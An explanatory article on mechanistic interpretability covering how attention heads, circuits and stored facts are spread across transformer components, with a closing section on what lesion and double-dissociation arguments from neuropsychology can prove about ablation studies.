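Most attention heads have no obvious job, even though heads look like good candidates for localization. A model has far fewer heads than MLP neurons, each head has its own weights, and researchers can switch one off and leave the rest alone. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an attempt to interpret GPT-2's heads that failed for more than 90 percent of them.

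### Where to look and what to copy

A head has two parts. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") determines which earlier positions the head reads from, and the OV circuit (for "output" and "value") determines what it copies from them. Let $x_t$ be the residual stream at the current position and $x_s$ the stream at an earlier one. Leaving out some rescaling and the effect of distance, the QK circuit gives each earlier position a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

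$$\text{score}(t,s) = x_t^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_s, \qquad A(t,s) = \frac{e^{\text{score}(t,s)}}{\sum_{r} e^{\text{score}(t,r)}}$$

The head then adds the weighted sum $\sum_s A(t,s)\, W_{OV}\, x_s$ to the stream at the current position. Because the weights add up to 1, more attention to one position leaves less for the others. A position with a score of 3 gets 88 percent of the attention if the only other position scores 1, but 27 percent if the other position scores 4.

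The clearest example of a head with a single function is the induction head, which continues text that has occurred before. Suppose "Harry Potter" appears early in a passage and "Harry" appears again later. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies "Harry" forward by one position, so the residual stream at "Potter" records that the previous token was "Harry". At the second "Harry", the induction head's QK circuit matches the current token to that record, so the head attends to "Potter". Its OV circuit then copies "Potter" as the prediction.

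Switching off induction heads substantially impairs this ability. He and colleagues measured how much each of the 144 heads in Pythia-160M, a small model, contributed to induction. The top head contributed more than four times as much as the next. That is about as local as any behaviour in a transformer gets, though four other heads also contributed noticeably.

### Two heads and too many rules

Attention superposition is the idea that a layer can carry out more attention behaviours than it has heads, by spreading each behaviour over several heads and using each head for several behaviours. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* proposed it based on a toy model that learned skip-trigrams, rules that predict a token from the current token and one earlier token. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier, "in" is often followed by "mind" and "at" by "bay".

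A single head has trouble implementing both rules at once. If it attends back to "keep" from either "in" or "at", its OV circuit receives only "keep" and copies the same information, so it promotes both "mind" and "bay" in either case. When the researchers trained small models on more such rules than there were heads, the models encoded each rule in at least two heads. This looked like the superposition of features in a space with too few dimensions.

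Two months later the same team found that two heads are enough for many such rules. The first head always attends to the current token and promotes whatever would follow if "keep" had occurred. If "keep" has occurred, the second head attends to it and adds nothing. Otherwise, the second head attends to the current token and cancels the first head's contribution.

| Earlier text | Current token | First head | Second head | Total |
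|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains "keep" | in | + mind | nothing | + mind |
| contains "keep" | at | + bay | nothing | + bay |
| no "keep" | in | + mind | − mind | nothing |
| no "keep" | at | + bay | − bay | nothing |

More rules that begin with "keep" can be added without adding heads. Trained models did not divide the work this neatly, since each head handled some of the rules. Even so, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* no longer expressed confidence that "attention head superposition" was the right description. The toy model had seemed to need more heads than it contained only because nobody yet understood its algorithm, and the same mistake is easy to make with a real model.

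A later toy model, which Anthropic described in January 2024, is harder to explain away. A network had to combine five attention behaviours, each with its own attention pattern and OV weights, into two heads. The five behaviours formed a geometric pattern much like those that features had formed in the earlier toy models of superposition. This happened when the OV weights were mostly zero, and tended not to happen otherwise. However, the network was given the attention patterns and only had to add them up, whereas a real head has to produce its pattern through a QK circuit and a softmax.

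### Features that several heads carry

*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, April 2025) reported a test on a real 18-layer language model. The team trained multitoken transcoders, which are transcoders for attention layers instead of MLP layers. Each transcoder feature also has to move between positions.

A multitoken transcoder works in three steps. An encoder calculates how active feature $i$ is at each earlier position, $f_i(s)$. The feature then moves to the current position along a mixture of the attention patterns of the model's own heads, with a learned weight $w_{ih}$ for each head $h$:

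$$g_i(t) = \sum_s \Big(\sum_h w_{ih}\,A_h(t,s)\Big) f_i(s)$$

Finally, a decoder adds $g_i(t)$ times the feature's output direction to the layer's predicted output. A mixture of heads can be more selective than any single head in it. If one head divides its attention equally between a name and a comma, and another between the same name and a verb, their sum gives the name twice as much weight as the comma or the verb.

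The researchers then trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restriction would have made little difference if every attention behaviour belonged to a single head. The single-head features were also harder to interpret and more often linked unrelated tokens.

This is good evidence that single heads are the wrong units for many behaviours, but weaker evidence for superposition, because division of labour between heads could produce the same gap. If one head produces a behaviour in some texts and another does so in others, the restricted version needs two features where the full version needs one, even if neither head does anything else. The full version also builds its patterns as the toy model does, by adding up existing patterns.

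Jermyn and colleagues also looked for behaviours that span layers. They trained an SAE on what the heads in layers 4 and 10 read from the residual stream, and compared it with a separate SAE for each layer. The joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the separate SAEs combined. The team considers this significant evidence that attention representations cross layers. But both layers read from the same residual stream, so information that stays in the stream between them would appear in both. The joint SAE could then represent that information with one feature instead of two, which would halve the count even if the two layers used it for unrelated things. The team asked readers to treat all of these results like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

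He et al., at Fudan University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute, tried to separate the behaviours with another method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention. It replaces a layer's heads with thousands of much simpler ones. Each new head copies information along a single direction, and only the strongest few act on each token. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 new heads replace the 12 in each layer, and 64 act on each token. The team also applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B.

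Many of the new heads have recognisable functions, such as induction for last names. Others can be understood only as a group. For the prompt "36+62=", three of these heads in Llama fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Like the neurons in the monkey's motor cortex, each head has a definite role but provides only partial information.

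The team also traced each new head in Pythia back to the original ones, counting how many originals it took to account for 90 percent of its output. The main text puts the share of new heads that draw on more than one original at about a quarter, but the detailed results in the appendix put it at about half:

| Original heads needed | Share of new heads |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1/2 |
| 2 | about 1/4 |
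| 3 | about 1/8 |
| more than 3 | about 1/8 |

One new head, which performs induction only for the word "you", draws almost equally on two original heads. Both are induction heads, so this looks more like two heads sharing one function than like one function hidden among several others. The figures also depend on the method. The new heads learn their own QK circuits, so they can reproduce the layer's output without attending to the same tokens as the original heads. And because each new head can copy only along one direction, the method has to split a broad behaviour such as induction into many narrow ones.

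### Looking at the previous token

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies Goodfire's method of splitting weights into working parts to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. One of the six heads in the second layer is a typical previous-token head, but it gives the previous token only about 60 percent of its attention, and several of the other heads also attend to that token.

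The team found one part of the query weights that most of these heads share. Removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other part made no visible difference. Switching off only the typical previous-token head would have left much of the behaviour in place. The method favours descriptions with few parts, so it tends to treat similar behaviour in several heads as one part. But the heads can share this part only if their queries depend on the same direction in the residual stream.

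Several heads may attend to the previous token because each head in this model can copy only 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Heads that copy different dimensions can together carry over more of that token's information. The heads did seem to read from largely separate parts of the stream, although the team calls this evidence weak. Another behaviour in the same layer, connecting verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it" or "there", was concentrated in one head, with a smaller contribution from a second.

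Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish a distributed behaviour like this from attention superposition, a term they reserve for layers whose computations outnumber the heads used for them. Luger, Kamath and colleagues wrote in *HeadVis* (May 2026) that they suspected attention superposition was real but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They want to see a behaviour that is hard to see in any one head but clear when several are viewed together. Previous-token attention does not meet that standard, because it is visible in individual heads. Jermyn, who co-wrote both Anthropic papers, had written with colleagues a year earlier that they were more confident that superposition exists across heads and layers. The two statements are compatible, because average performance can support a hypothesis before anyone has found a clear example.

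### Why a head looks where it does

Most feature methods don't explain why a head attends where it does. An SAE trained on a layer's output can identify what the heads copied, and a multitoken transcoder also records which positions the information moved between, but both take the attention patterns as given. Attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another through a model, originally took them as given too. The graph for "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" showed that the model predicted "Sally" because it had attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it had attended there.

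Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing half with QK attributions. They write the stream at each of the two positions as a sum of SAE features, with activities $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $u_i$ and $v_j$. The attention score then splits into one term for each pair of features:

$$\text{score}(t,s) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, b_j \left(u_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms for biases and reconstruction error}$$

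Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs mattered most. In the Aunt Sally example, the heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally", only in the input to these heads' QK circuits, the model began to suggest other aunts' names.

The intervention had to cover 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads, because other heads changed where they attended and made up for the loss. When the other heads' attention was held fixed, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough. Induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku is therefore much less local than the usual account of a single induction head suggests.

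QK attributions also revealed an unexpected mechanism. When the researchers asked the model whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and others did so if they clashed. The model did not seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. Scaling up the output of one such head could also reverse the answer, though scaling up several had a stronger effect. The same heads appeared to check sums such as 18+5=23.

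The scores are still not a full explanation, because the softmax makes positions compete for attention. A head can implement "read A if it is present, otherwise B" by scoring A higher, and the terms for B alone will not show this. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every position, but someone has to find the important competitor by hand. Reconstruction error can also hide the inputs, as it did when they tried to find out how the model recognises the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

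Replacing the QK circuit with a list of simple matches has proved difficult too. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of features, one for the query and one for the key. Nearly all of the contribution came from about a thousand induction features, and the reconstruction remained poor. The replacement heads built by He and colleagues likewise got much worse when their QK circuit had fewer dimensions than the original. A head may have to match several things at once. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for small sets of dimensions in which queries and keys align, and finds some that correspond to categories of meaning.

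### Heads with several jobs, or one broad one

HeadVis is a tool for examining what a head does across ordinary text instead of on one chosen task. Luger and colleagues applied it to heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had already studied. One of them helps the model measure the length of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. The model splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the same head also attends from the second part to the first. It also connects the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each of the three behaviours.

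This head is polysemantic because it does three unrelated jobs, but that does not show that it uses superposition. Unlike an MLP neuron, which has a single output vector, a head can write in many directions, so it could write years in one direction and line lengths in another without overlap. The researchers have not determined whether this head does so.

Even this head's behaviour was not fully predictable from the examples and the QK attributions. When the team tried each year from 1000 to 1999 in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, although both had suggested that it handled the whole range.

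A head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions may have one general function, which is to find whatever the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. Anderson's neural reuse is a similar idea about areas of the cortex. The head seemed at first to have even more functions, because it was also active in sentiment classification and in dialogues between two speakers, and different features drove it in each case. But its activity formed one continuous cloud, and its OV circuit always copied what the head attended to. When Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights, the result was close to those for other features that mark content as relevant, although these features were almost unrelated in the residual stream. They consider a single general function their best guess, but they examined only a handful of examples and have no description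 of it precise enough to test.

A third head, which connects places and people, tends to attend to the item that does not belong. The team tested this account with 185 sentences that each named five cities and described them all as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. The head's weights explain why. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.17. After the head's query and key weights transform them, the average is −0.47, while for cities elsewhere it is close to zero.

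On natural text the pattern is much less clear. Some of the head's strongest examples do not involve places, and others involve places that all belong together. In one passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. QK attributions showed that an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a", so the head was again connecting a country with something from a different one. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, but with the other 51 African countries they tried, the median was only 0.27. The difference in country explains why "Zambia" attends so little to "a", but not why "Ivory Coast" attends to it so much more than most other countries do.

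## How widely spread are the circuits behind a behaviour or a fact?

Heads and MLP neurons work together, so researchers also try to find the whole circuit behind a behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made one of the first detailed attempts in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They asked how GPT-2 small, an older model with 144 attention heads, chooses between two names to complete a sentence. One example begins with Mary and John going to a store and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification.

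### Twenty-six heads to pick a name

The team worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced what it sent along one route with what it would have sent if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. They measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell, then looked for the heads that fed the important ones. They found 26 heads in seven groups.

| Heads | What they do |
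|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal where it was |
| Previous token | Copy "John" to the position just after the first "John" |
| Induction | At the second "John", attend to that next position and signal the repeat as well |
| S-inhibition | At the end of the sentence, use these signals to turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
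| Negative name mover | Attend to names and make the model less likely to say them |
| Backup name mover | Copy "Mary" if the regular name movers are off |

Induction heads usually continue repeated text, but here the model uses their output to mark where "John" first appeared, which one would not expect from their usual function.

The circuit includes 26 heads, or 18 percent of the model's total. Each group of heads matters only at particular positions in the sentence, so the circuit makes up 1.1 percent of all combinations of a head and a position.

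When the team fixed all the other heads at their average values, these 26 still produced 87 percent of the preference. A circuit half the size, without the backup and negative heads, did about as well, so we can't tell from this score how many heads are involved. In a harder test, the team removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checked whether the preference fell by the same amount in both. It did when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for sets that would make the two results differ, they found a gap nearly as large as the original preference.

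The circuit also explains only part of the task. The average values came from sentences with the same grammar, so they already indicated that a name should come next, and the 26 heads only had to select which one. The MLPs were also left running. Disabling any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but disabling all the later MLPs together destroyed the ability.

### Many parts, redundant parts and shared parts

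This circuit can be called "distributed" in three senses. It has many parts, because separate heads find the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one. Some parts are redundant. When the team disabled all three name movers, backup heads took over and the preference fell by only 5 percent. Some parts, such as the induction heads, are also shared with other behaviours.

Each property requires its own test. Researchers test how many parts a behaviour needs by keeping only a chosen set of parts and checking whether the model still produces the behaviour. They test for redundancy by removing parts one at a time and then together. They test for sharing by removing a part and checking everything else the model can do, so sharing is the hardest property to rule out. The gradual loss that Lashley saw in rats could have come from many separate parts or from redundant copies.

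A circuit can also have one property without the others. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone. Either circuit would be a small explanation that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, but disabling only that circuit would leave the behaviour unchanged.

If circuits share parts, it is also unclear where one ends and another begins. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that this is the main source of confusion, and that researchers have wrongly treated it as an implementation detail.

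### How an attribution graph works

Wang's team studied one kind of sentence. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which trace the steps behind a model's answer to any single prompt.

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder. Like an ordinary transcoder, it predicts the output of MLP layers from a few active features, but each feature can contribute to its own layer and every later one. They then replace the MLPs with these features to get a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. On prompts that an 18-layer model completed correctly but without great confidence, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original only half the time.

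They then correct the copy for the prompt they want to study. At each layer and position, they add an error node, which is the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. They also hold the attention patterns and the rescaling at the values the real model used. The corrected copy gives exactly the real model's output for that prompt.

With those steps fixed, the features affect one another in a simple way. If a feature $s$ has activity $a_s$ and a connection of weight $w_{s\to t}$ to a later feature $t$, it contributes

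$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

and the contributions add up to the input of $t$. For example, a feature with an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2. If another has an activity of 3 and a weight of −0.2, it contributes −0.6, and the total is 1.4. In the graph, the features, error nodes, input tokens and possible outputs are nodes, and these contributions are the arrows between them.

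Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph to the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. The apparent size of the circuit depends on how much they prune. The table gives the results for a prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness is roughly the share of input to the important nodes that comes from nodes the graph still explains.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
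|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Finally, they group similar features by hand and test the result on the original model. They suppress or amplify one group and check whether the other groups and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features for saying a capital. Both groups then activate features for saying "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, as if the model had memorised that the two go together.

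When the team suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". (In Llama, Arora and colleagues found MLP neurons for the same intermediate step.)

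The model therefore uses the state as a step, and this route can override the direct one. It is less clear how much each route contributes to an ordinary answer, because the researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, and these features are never negative in normal operation.

Parallel routes need not be redundant. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one route computes the last digit and another the approximate size of the sum, and neither could give the right answer alone. When Ameisen's team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The answer was still in the nineties, but it now ended in the last digit of 9 + 9 instead of 6 + 9.

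Lindsey and colleagues found several routes active in almost every prompt they studied. This is good evidence that circuits usually have many parts, but testing whether a particular route is redundant requires removing it.

### What the graphs leave out

The researchers say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. The published examples are successes, so we can't infer from them how compact a typical circuit is.

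Error nodes account for some of the failures. They influence later features, but the graph does not show what causes them. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and still left a reconstruction error of about 22 percent. When someone asked Claude for malware in deliberately garbled spelling, almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

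Holding attention patterns fixed hides other steps. When Claude was asked to pick the year in which the Second World War ended, it chose option B, 1945. The graph linked the answer to a feature for the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. QK attributions, a later method, have only partly filled this gap.

A cross-layer transcoder can also make a circuit look more compact than it is. With ordinary transcoders, one per layer, the graph for an analogy about Copenhagen contained a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in the first layer. If the model actually builds up the signal over many layers, the simpler graph hides this.

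Feature splitting has the opposite effect. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. We therefore can't count the model's own parts by counting the features in a graph.

### Where is a fact?

Facts are a useful test of localization because a model often can't work them out. Nothing in the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball, so the model must have stored the connection.

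Ameisen's team traced how their 18-layer model recalls that Michael Jordan plays basketball. Features activated by the words "plays" and "sport" raised the scores of sports in general, while features for Michael Jordan raised the score of basketball and lowered that of football. Suppressing either group strongly affected the answer and had a smaller effect on the other group. Some of the features that recognised the name also responded to other celebrities, and one responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

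Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many MLP neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable, and that a model recalls them through several paths.

If the fact had depended on one essential neuron, changing that neuron would have been enough, so this result suggests that the circuit has redundancy as well as many parts. The neurons are probably also shared between facts, because a concept related to one fact is usually related to others. However, "related" is a loose standard, and a neuron that meets it may contribute very little to the fact.

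Some knowledge seems much more local. Qwen2.5-7B has MLP neurons, mostly in its first six layers, that each respond to one person or thing, even when the text uses an alias, a misspelling or another language. Suppressing them stops the model from recalling facts about that entity, and activating a single neuron is often enough to make it recall them. The evidence in other models is weaker. These neurons may only identify the entity, while the facts about it are stored elsewhere.

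### How one set of weights can hold many facts

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, show how an MLP can store many facts in the same weights. They treat a fact as a pair of vectors, a key $k$ (such as France) and a value $v$ (Paris). The simplest such memory multiplies each number in the value by each number in the key and adds the results for all the facts:

$$W = \sum_j v_j k_j^{T}$$

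This resembles Hebb's rule, because a weight grows when the numbers at both its ends are large together. Reading the memory with the key $k_i$ gives

$$W k_i = v_i\,(k_i\cdot k_i) + \sum_{t\neq i} v_t\,(k_t\cdot k_i)$$

The first term is the right answer. The second is interference from every other fact whose key overlaps with this one.

Two facts are enough to show how this works. Let the keys be (0.8, 0.6) for France and (0.8, −0.6) for Japan, and let the values be (0.6, 0.8) for Paris and (−0.8, 0.6) for Tokyo. The memory is then

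$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -0.16 & 0.84 \\ 1.12 & 0.12 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both facts contribute to all four weights. The key for France gives Paris a score of 1 and Tokyo 0.28, and the key for Japan reverses the scores. Setting any one weight to zero leaves both answers right, but removing the weight of 0.84 cuts each right answer's lead from 0.72 to about 0.01. A researcher looking for the weight that holds "Paris" would find that every weight matters to some extent and that none stores only Paris.

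An MLP can store more facts than this because it transforms the key first. In Garcia and colleagues' version, each MLP neuron multiplies two random readings of the key. This approximately squares the overlap between two keys, so an overlap of 0.28 becomes 0.08, which reduces interference.

The team proved that for well-spread keys and values, the number of weights this MLP needs for $F$ facts grows in proportion to $F\log F$. This is the slowest growth possible for any method that stores a fixed number of bits in each weight. Giving each fact its own MLP neuron would be wasteful by comparison, because one neuron in Gemma 3 4B has 7,680 weights, while choosing one answer from a million takes only about 20 bits.

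In practice, the best version of the construction needed 6 to 10 times as many weights as an MLP trained in the usual way, although the best earlier method needed 10 to 104 times as many as this version. The team also found that a transformer could use the stored facts reliably only if the right answers had a large enough lead over the wrong ones, because attention produces a slightly inaccurate key. A lead of 0.01 would probably be too small.

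Garcia's team also proved that, under a mild condition, any MLP can be rewritten as a memory of this kind. That includes an MLP with a separate neuron for each fact, so the theorem does not show that facts are distributed. The argument from capacity is better evidence, but it shows what an efficient memory could look like, not what language models have learned. The team analysed MLPs they had constructed themselves, in one-layer transformers.

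Real models also seem to differ from the construction. Its MLP neurons take random readings, so we wouldn't expect them to mean anything individually, but the neurons that Shone and Dunlap found usually did. This may be because real facts are related, so a model that stores a thousand facts about France can reuse the same neurons for many of them.

### Splitting the weights

Circuits may look spread out partly because heads, MLP neurons and features are the wrong units. Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts and aims for the model to need only a few of them for any one input.

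In the version that Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey published in 2025, a second network estimates how much each part matters for a given input. During training, the method shrinks the parts with low estimated importance by random amounts and penalises any resulting change in the model's output, as well as the use of many parts. In a small network that stores five features in two dimensions, like the pentagon described earlier, the method recovered five parts, one for each feature.

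Whether a behaviour looks localized can depend on how the model is divided into parts. In Goodfire's 2026 study, previous-token behaviour was spread over several attention heads, but most of those heads shared one part of the query weights. The behaviour was therefore largely local when described in terms of these weight parts instead of heads.

The main drawback of parameter decomposition is how much compute it takes. The first version took too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings for anything but very small networks. Even the model in Goodfire's study has less than a hundredth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B.

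### Training models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained new models in which most weights had to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. For each of several simple Python tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its ability to do the task.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it. The circuit needed two MLP neurons and one attention head. One neuron detected quotation marks and the other distinguished single from double ones. The head used the first signal to find the opening mark and copied the second to the end of the string. Across the tasks, circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

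These circuits are small because training forced the models to use few connections. They show that a transformer can do the tasks with a few readable parts, but an ordinary model may do the same tasks differently. Gao's team tried to connect sparse models to existing ordinary ones, but the results are preliminary. Sparse models also need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

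## What does damage to a part prove about its function?

Most claims about circuits in language models rest partly on ablation, and neurologists have reasoned from injured brains in much the same way since Broca. Hughlings Jackson warned that locating the damage that destroys speech is not the same as locating speech, and his warning applies to transformers too. An ablation is much more precise than a stroke, but in both cases the researcher sees only what the rest of the system does without the missing part and has to infer what that part did.

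### The argument from double dissociation

Damage to both temporal lobes makes it hard to tell things apart by sight. If a patient with this damage can still tell them apart by touch, the temporal lobes might serve sight and not touch, or they might serve both, with sight being easier to disrupt. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber argued that to decide between these explanations, researchers also need a second patient, with damage somewhere else, who has trouble telling things apart by touch but not by sight. This pair of results is called a double dissociation.

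If A is the site of the first patient's damage and B the site of the second's, the argument runs roughly as follows, as Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* (2010):

1. Damage at A impairs sight, so sight depends on an area that includes A.
2. Damage at B leaves sight intact, so that area does not extend to B.
3. Damage at B impairs touch, so touch is not simply the sturdier of two abilities that share the same tissue.
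4. Sight therefore needs something at A that touch does not need, and by the same reasoning touch needs something at B that sight does not need.

The argument assumes that the two brains were organised the same way before the injuries, and that the undamaged parts go on working as before. Its conclusion is narrow, because A might also serve hearing.

Results of this kind have overturned established theories. In the 1960s, the leading theory was that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. H.M. fitted this theory, because he could repeat six digits but could not form lasting memories of new events. Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice then described K.F., who could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Shallice had told Warrington that this pattern was "theoretically impossible" when he first heard about K.F.

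Shallice later showed that a careless definition of double dissociation lets in false cases. Suppose one system performs two tasks. As damage to the system increases, performance on task 1 holds up at first and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with mild damage | 95% | 70% |
| Patient with severe damage | 10% | 30% |

Two patients with damage to the same system can show opposite strengths. The first does better at task 1 than at task 2, and the second does the reverse, even though the second is worse than the first at both tasks. Shallice therefore requires each patient to outperform the other at one task. More damage to a single system should not improve performance on either task, so different amounts of damage cannot produce this stricter pattern.

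### Undamaged parts that stop working

*Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* (Farah, 1994) argues against what Farah called the locality assumption, that undamaged parts of the brain work as they did before the damage. One of her examples was patients who lose much of their knowledge of living things but still know about tools and furniture. The obvious explanation is that the brain stores knowledge of living things separately.

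Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, reproduced a selective impairment in knowledge of living things using a network with no separate store for that knowledge. The network had visual units for what things look like and functional units for what they do or are for. Knowledge of living things relied more on the visual units, so damage to those units impaired it most. The damage also impaired functional knowledge of living things, even though the functional units were intact, because they normally depended on support from the visual units. A researcher who assumed locality would have wrongly concluded that both kinds of unit were damaged.

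*Local representations without the locality assumption*, a reply to Farah, accepts this criticism but denies that it favours distributed representations. That seems right, because the visual and functional units in Farah and McClelland's own network were separate groups with different roles, even though damage to one group affected the other. Strong interaction between parts makes lesions harder to interpret, but it doesn't mean the parts all do the same thing.

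### Two lesions in one network

Two patients with the same reading disorder seemed to show that the brain reads concrete and abstract words separately. One read 55 percent of abstract words correctly and 36 percent of concrete ones, while the other read 13 percent of abstract words and 67 percent of concrete ones. Each patient did better than the other on one kind of word, so the pair meets Shallice's stricter requirement.

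Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined the same pattern in a network with no separate systems for concrete and abstract words. The network had learned to turn 40 written words into meanings and the meanings into sounds. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, explain that concrete words had more features of meaning, so they benefited more from feedback connections that refined the network's first rough estimate of a word's meaning. Abstract words relied more on the forward connections from the letters. Cutting the forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, and cutting the feedback connections mainly impaired concrete ones.

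McClelland and Lupyan produced another double dissociation in a single network that learned the past tenses of English verbs. The intact network got every verb right. When they removed 80 percent of its connections before training, it got 75 percent of regular verbs right but only 22 percent of irregular ones. When they left the network undamaged and changed only the training examples, often deleting the regular ending, it got 38 percent of regular verbs right and 97 percent of irregular ones.

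Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), gives the most detailed reply. In a small network, each unit matters so much that removing a few can produce a dissociation in almost any direction. These dissociations disappear in networks with many more units than the task requires. Usually only a one-way effect remains, in which irregular items fail before equally common regular ones. Plaut's result is different because the two sets of connections have different functions. Bullinaria thinks the only remaining disagreement is whether to call those sets modules.

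Plaut's network refutes the inference from a double dissociation to separate systems for concrete and abstract words. It also shows that the fourth step of Teuber's argument is slightly too strong. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, so the lesions showed only that the two kinds of word depended on each set to different degrees.

The way researchers select cases can also mislead them. Plaut found that lesions of equal size in the same network had widely varying effects, and warned against relying on single patients. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that apparent double dissociations in their own network were only the two tails of a bell curve. Researchers who examine hundreds of patients, or ablate hundreds of attention heads, and report the two most striking cases may find a double dissociation by chance. Repeating the test on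 new data guards against this.

Davies argues that none of this discredits the method, because a double dissociation was never a logical proof. It is evidence for separate components only if they explain the results better than the alternatives do, and networks like Plaut's have added to those alternatives.

### Damage at a distance

An injury can also silence healthy tissue far away by depriving it of input. Neurologists call this diaschisis, a term that *Characterization of structural and functional network organization after focal prefrontal lesions* (2022) traces to Constantin von Monakow. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a clear example in songbirds in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Briefly silencing one song region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing at once, but permanently destroying the region causes only a temporary deficit. The bird can evidently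 learn or recover how to sing without the region. Its singing fails at first because suddenly silencing the region disturbs the circuits that normally receive its signals.

A second lesion can reduce the deficit caused by the first. In 1966 James Sprague removed a large area of visual cortex on one side of cats' brains, and the cats stopped responding to things on the opposite side. The deficit was severe and normally permanent, but it diminished when Sprague also damaged a midbrain structure on the side opposite the first lesion. Valero-Cabré, Toba and colleagues revisit this "Sprague effect" in *Perturbation-driven paradoxical facilitation of visuo-spatial function* (2019).

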